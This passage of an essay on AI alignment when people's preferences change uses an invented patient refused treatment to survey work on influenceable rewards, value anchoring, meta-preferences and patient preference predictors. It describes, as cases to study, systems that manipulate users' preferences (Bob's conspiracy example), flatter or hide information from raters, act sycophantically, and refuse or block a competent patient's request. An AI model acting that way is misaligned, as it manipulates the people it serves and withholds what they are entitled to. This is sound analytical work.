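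The second figure is hard to get because each patient is either treated or refused. Suppose the system refuses 100 people whom it expects to adapt well and treats 100 others. Even if 95 people in each group are glad, we can't tell how either group would have felt under the other decision. If the hospital once had 100 doses for 200 patients and drew lots, comparing those patients would be fairer. Where there are enough doses, a hospital could get the same evidence only by refusing people at random, which is a poor way to treat people who have asked for help.

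The auditor should also count the requests. All 100 patients at the first hospital asked for the treatment and none of them got it, which a 95 percent accuracy score doesn't reflect. The auditor should ask patients separately about the refusal, since those who are glad of the recovery may still object to having been refused.

### Rewards that change under the system's influence

Researchers on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people want, face a mathematical version of this problem. Many systems learn by reinforcement. They try actions, receive numerical rewards and come to favour the actions that earn the most. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible situations, the actions open to the system, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for a policy, or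 rule for acting, with the highest expected total reward. In this model, one fixed reward function has to represent everything the person wants.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops the assumption that the reward function is fixed. Its model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five elements.

| Element | What it contains | For Ines |
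|---|---|---|
| S | The situations that can arise | Injured, on the ward, recovered, treated |
| Θ | The person's possible cognitive states, meaning anything about her that affects her ratings | Ines now, after the ordeal, and after being spared |
| A | The system's actions | Giving or withholding the treatment |
| T | How likely each next situation and cognitive state is, given the present ones and the action | Withholding leads to the ward, and in time to an Ines who prizes what she found there |
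| R with subscript θ | A separate reward function for each cognitive state θ | Each Ines's own ratings |

They call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Ines's case is ambiguous in this sense.

In one small example, Bob has an AI system that can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Before that change, Bob never wants to see them, even if he later becomes someone who likes them. The conspiracy theorist always wants to see them. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob still hates the material, and each later exposure scores +100 because by then he likes it. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than the system would get by leaving him alone. So a system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at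 each moment will convert him, as long as it plans at least three steps ahead.

The number of years the system counts matters for Ines too. Suppose she would rate each year on the ward at 2, each year after it at 16, and each year of a life without the ordeal at 12. Over five years, the ordeal totals 2 + 2 + 3 × 16 = 52 and the treatment 60. Over ten years, the ordeal totals 132 and the treatment 120. The same system would grant her request if its designers had it count five years and refuse it if they had it count ten. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases in which a person can change once and can't change back. If the changed person's long-run average reward is higher than any the system could achieve without changing her, changing her is the best policy over a long enough period.

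Shortening the period a system looks ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. Misleading headlines get clicks today but lose the website its readers' trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose them.

### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight rules for deciding whose ratings the system should maximise. The table applies these rules to Ines. The rule that scores each moment uses the yearly figures above, and the others use the earlier whole-life ratings. Those ratings were 12 for being spared and 4 for the ordeal, and they change to 6 and 16 only if she goes through it. "The default" is whatever happens if the system does nothing.

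| Rule | Whose ratings count | What it favours for Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self she is at each moment | The ordeal, over a long enough period |
| Final reward | The self she ends up as | The ordeal, by 16 to 12 |
| Initial reward | The self she starts as | The treatment, by 12 to 4 |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have been under the default | The default, if most of her life is still to come |
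| Constrained real-time reward | The self she is at each moment, provided that her preferences develop as they would have under the default | The default |
| Myopic reward | Her present self, looking one step ahead | The treatment |
| Privileged reward | One self, whom the designer picks | Whatever that self prefers |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become | The default |

Each rule is flawed. Final reward formalises retrospective endorsement. It ignores what the person thought before the system changed her, so it leaves the system free to change her preferences. Under this rule, the system would get more reward by converting Bob even if it had only one step in which to act. Initial reward can lock people into the preferences they started with, or lead them into a life they will hate. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that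 maximises his initial ratings urges him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, however much he comes to dislike the life.

The last and most careful rule in the table, unambiguous desirability (UD), is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The system may do something only if every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as the default. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for any self without making another worse off. The drawback is that often only the default passes. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either tends to produce influence that people may not want or is too averse to risk.

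What the cautious rules imply for Ines depends on what counts as doing nothing. If it means leaving the treatment in the cupboard, the default is the ordeal. Giving her the treatment then fails the test of unambiguous desirability, because the Ines who has been through the ordeal rates being spared at 6 and the ordeal at 16. A rule meant to protect people from unwanted influence would therefore send her through two painful years against her will. But if the hospital normally fills such requests, doing nothing unusual means giving her the treatment. Withholding it then fails the test, because she now rates the ordeal at 4 and the treatment at 12. Only the default differs between the two cases. When an AI system controls something that people need, whoever defines inaction therefore makes much of the decision, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it can be difficult to say what inaction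 amounts to in practice.

Carroll and colleagues make a related point with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, but she doesn't want it to while she is tired. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she is tired. Mathematically, her case is identical to Bob's, with the same actions, changes and numbers. Yet many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories. If both judgments are right, no rule based only on the numbers can get both cases right.

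People who defend hardship tend to liken Ines to Diana, while people who object to it tend to liken her to Bob. Facts such as whether Diana hired the trainer in order to be pushed might settle which comparison is right, but more precise ratings won't. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument depends partly on leaving such facts out, but doubt that designers could include them all in the rewards.

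These examples are tiny, and they show only that each rule can fail, not how often it would. But the model assumes that the system already knows every reward function and exactly how its actions would change them, so the difficulties would remain even if every forecast were perfect. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that a person has one "true reward function" behind the changing ones. That would require a correct way to combine the ratings of the person's different selves, and the paper's comparison gives no evidence of one.

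### Ratings given in hindsight

Companies commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Carroll and colleagues liken the standard version to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can therefore earn a good score by flattering its raters or hiding information from them.

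In 2025, Liang and colleagues studied training language models with simulated hindsight feedback, in which advice is rated after a simulation of its results. A customer may be pleased when a chatbot tells her a television has the feature she wants, then unhappy when she gets it home and finds that it doesn't. If she rates the chatbot at that later point, her rating is less likely to reward it for misleading her.

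Learning from hindsight works for the television because the customer wants the same thing throughout and only learns whether she got it. Ines would learn something on the ward too, but she would also come to care about different things. A model trained on her hindsight would earn a high score whether it withheld the treatment or gave it. If the scores reflected how strongly she felt, the ordeal would score 16 and the treatment 12. Hindsight corrects for what a person didn't know, but a designer who trains on it without separating new knowledge from changed values in effect gives all the weight to the person's last self.

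Simulating the hindsight adds a further problem, because the verdict then comes from a model's guess about how Ines would feel, and any bias in that guess passes into the training. If all the simulated patients got through the recovery, the trained system will have learnt only what such patients say.

### Anchoring people to their past

The opposite mistake is to give a person's earlier selves all the weight, and two works from 2026 address it. Kanwal and Tran treat alignment as managing how a user's preferences develop over the long term, so that the development stays coherent and grounded. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero) presents a model that extends the question to whole populations.

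In the model, every person has a personal AI assistant, and the assistant keeps an estimate of that person's values. Because it builds the estimate from past behaviour, the estimate always trails a little behind the person. The assistant then influences the person through conversation, and so pulls her back towards what she used to value. This is what anchoring means here. For a single person and assistant, two equations describe it:

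dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

V is the person's values, M is the assistant's estimate of them, and E is the values that would serve her best in present conditions. The assistant pulls her towards its estimate with strength α, she learns from her surroundings at rate w, and the assistant updates its estimate at rate λ. If conditions change at a steady speed, she ends up trailing them by (α + λ)/(λw) steps. The table gives this lag for w = 0.05, the default used by Tomašev and his co-authors.

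| Assistant's pull (α) | Assistant's speed of updating (λ) | How far the person trails behind conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 20 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 steps |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 steps |

In this model, a person's utility falls as the distance between her values and E grows, so any fixed pull above zero lowers her utility, and a stronger pull lowers it more. In simulations of 1,000 people with their assistants, where each person had values along 60 dimensions, a stronger pull also lowered the population's utility and slowed its recovery from a sudden change in conditions. After a very large change, a population with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with a pull of 0.5 did not recover.

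The people who are stuck have little reason to notice. They keep using the assistant as long as its estimate of their values matches the values they hold, and the two stay close because both have fallen behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. A sycophantic assistant, one that tells people what they want to hear, makes the trap harder to escape by hiding any mismatch. If assistants slow changes in people's values, institutions that follow what most people value can change more slowly too.

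Their remedy is to weaken the assistant's pull when a person's values are far from what conditions require, and return it to normal once she has caught up. In their simulations, this worked best when the assistant also updated its estimate faster during the change. Otherwise, it kept its old estimate and dragged her back towards it when the pull returned.

Tomašev and colleagues' main result follows almost directly from how they set up the equations. In the simple version, only two things act on the person, and one of them, E, is good for her by definition, so a pull towards anything else can only do harm. They acknowledge this. They point out that conditions can change for the worse, for instance when protections for human rights erode, and that an attachment to older values might then protect people. They also list simplifications, such as giving every person an assistant with the same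 settings, and say that simulations can't replace studies of real users.

The remedy has a more basic problem in Ines's case, because there is no E. To weaken its pull at the right time, an assistant has to measure how far she is from the values she ought to have, and it is disputed whether she ought to have the values she would form on the ward.

Tomašev and colleagues connect their result with Paul and Pettigrew. They write that an assistant that learns only from the past gives no weight to a person's future selves and may keep her from experiences through which people grow. But the anchoring in their model comes from conversation, and they assume that the assistant carries out each request faithfully, however strong its pull. Their result is therefore no argument for refusing a request, even to let Ines face the two years.

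How strong such a pull is remains an empirical question, but there is some evidence that conversations with AI systems can change people's minds for a while. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which short dialogues with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average for at least two months. They also cite Tsirtsis and colleagues (2026), who model how AI systems that mediate people's messages to each other can amplify biases across a network. So a system that discusses the recovery with Ines and then forecasts her attitude may be forecasting an attitude it helped produce.

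### Preferences about preferences

Bob and Diana might differ in what they think of their own preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of attitude that a list of likes and dislikes leaves out: meta-preferences, which are preferences about what one prefers, and preference-change preferences, which are about how one's preferences change. One of the recommender article's authors dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. He would presumably welcome a cookery course that taught him to like them, but he might still object to a website that secretly changed his taste to sell him mushrooms.

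Before it acts, an AI system could ask Ines whether she would like to become someone for whom work matters less, and whether she would accept a hospital refusing her treatment to bring that about. She might say yes to one and no to the other. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could ask for consent before it shows people something likely to change them, and they compare this to the age ratings and warnings on films.

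Ashton and Franklin also explain that this could fail if the system changed a person's meta-preferences first, because she would then truthfully consent to the rest. They cite chronic illness as a transformative experience that can also alter what people want to want, so Ines should be asked before the recovery.

Meta-preferences, or preferences about preferences, also complicate the idea of an informed preference. Designers who want a system to serve people's real interests often aim at what a person would prefer with full information, no pressure and plenty of time to reflect. Franklin and colleagues reply that favoring these conditions is itself a meta-preference. Some people think their truest preferences come out in strong emotion, not calm reflection. To forecast what an informed Ines would want, a system therefore has to know which state of mind she would trust, and it can't learn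 this from her records if she has never had a view about it. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. If Ines vaguely wishes she cared less about work but badly wants the treatment, the vague wish isn't enough reason to refuse her.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept informed preferences as a partial solution. If someone's preferences change only because she learns more, a system can reasonably aim at what she would prefer once she had learnt it. They think this fails when her values change, because her new preferences are then in no sense better informed or more rational than the old ones. They don't think averaging over her different selves solves this, because it leaves open how to weigh them and ignores the practical unity that makes her one person.

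One proposal is that a general-purpose assistant should aim to be a good assistant, not to satisfy anyone's preferences as fully as possible. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person values. It recognises that some choices are hard because neither option is better, and it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know the answer. It lets her values change without manipulating or restricting them.

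This suits Ines well, since such an assistant would give her both forecasts and then do as she asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests, which is sensible if a user who is trying to save money asks for help with an expensive impulse purchase. This part of the proposal could be used to argue against doing what Ines asks, but it concerns values a person already has. Ines values her work and wants to get back to it, so her values support her request. The proposal also relies on a shared idea of which changes in people's values are acceptable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to work that out collectively.

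### Predicting a patient's choice

The closest practical case to the invented hospital is the personalised patient preference predictor, which bioethicists have proposed for patients who can no longer decide for themselves. Developers would further train a general language model on material about one patient, such as her messages, medical records and past treatment choices. If she became unconscious, her doctors or family would describe the decision to the model and get its estimate of what she would have chosen. An earlier proposal relied on statistics about people of similar age and background, while the personalised version is meant to capture what is particular to her.

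Researchers can measure the AI's accuracy with the kind of questionnaire they use to test surrogates, hiding people's answers from the model and counting how often it predicts them correctly. But people don't always give the same answer twice. If patients give the same answer only 85% of the time when researchers ask again a month later, a model that matches their first answers 85% of the time is about as accurate as the patients themselves. A model that matched 99% of the time would also be predicting the effects of whatever influenced patients on the day they filled in the form.

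An accuracy score for predictions of what patients would have decided needs an answer to compare each prediction with. Questionnaires provide one, though Broström objected that they answer a different question. The score can also hide cases where there is no fact about what the patient would have decided. For example, a predictor that matches 85 of 100 people's questionnaires would score 85% even if there were no such fact for some of them.

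| Group | People | Guesses that match the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| All reasonable versions of the person would choose the same | 60 | 57 |
| Different versions would choose differently | 40 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 85 |

For the 60 people where there is a fact about what they would have wanted, the model is right 95 percent of the time. For the other 40 there is no such fact, so the 28 matches show only that the model can guess what people write on forms. Averaging the two groups into 85 percent understates the model's reliability about the 60 and implies a reliability about the 40 that it can't have. More training data might raise the 28 matches to 38 without making any of those answers more correct.

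The predictor is also biased towards the patient's earlier selves. Everything she wrote comes from before the illness, so the predictor learns the preferences she had then, much as the assistant in the July 2026 model does. Her family may want this for a treatment that will leave her much as she was. But if she faces a long recovery that could change what she cares about, the predictor can at most estimate what she would have said before the illness. Training it on people who have come through the same recovery would bias it towards her later self instead.

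The predictor may still be useful when nobody can ask the patient anything. But for a patient like Ines, who can speak for herself, an estimate from her old emails would be worse evidence than her request.

### What an assessor should ask for

Anyone who assesses such a system, whether for a hospital, a regulator or the company that built it, should ask for its forecasts both for leaving the difficulty in place and for removing it before checking the accuracy of either. Each forecast should come with its source, including who chose the survey participants and who dropped out. The assessor should also ask what the system counts as doing nothing.

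| What the assessor asks for | The answer for Ines |
|---|---|
| Forecast if she goes through the ordeal | 95 in 100 similar people are glad of it |
| Forecast if she is spared | 95 in 100 similar people are glad to have missed it |
| What "want" refers to | Now, she wants the treatment. After the ordeal she would prefer the ordeal, and after being spared she would prefer having been spared. Her informed preference has no answer |
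| Weights on her earlier and later selves | The ordeal scores higher only if her present self gets less than a third of the weight, and she hasn't set any weights |
| Her view of a refusal | Unknown until somebody asks her |
| The claim that she would want to face this | Withheld |

In the last row, the system abstains. A workable rule is that it may report that someone would want an option only if that option ranks first on every reading of "want" that its operators treat as relevant, and under every set of weights the person hasn't ruled out. Otherwise it should report the separate answers without an overall verdict or a single percentage that averages them.

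The assessor has to make sure that the system abstains only from claiming what the patient would have wanted. If the software locks the cupboard whenever it can't reach a verdict, Ines goes through the two years because it abstained. When a competent patient has made a request and there is no other reason to refuse, the system should carry it out or pass it at once to someone who can. When the patient is unconscious, her doctors and family have to decide, and they should know that they are making a decision rather than reporting her wishes.

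A system that always abstained would pass this test but help nobody, so the assessor also needs cases with known answers. One is the variant of Ines's story in which the two years bring her nothing she comes to value. Every version of her then wants the treatment, so the system should not abstain. Another is her original story, told once with the treatment as the hospital's usual practice and once as an exception to it. Her wants are the same in both. If the system reports that she would want the ordeal in one and the treatment in the other, its verdict depends on the hospital's usual practice.
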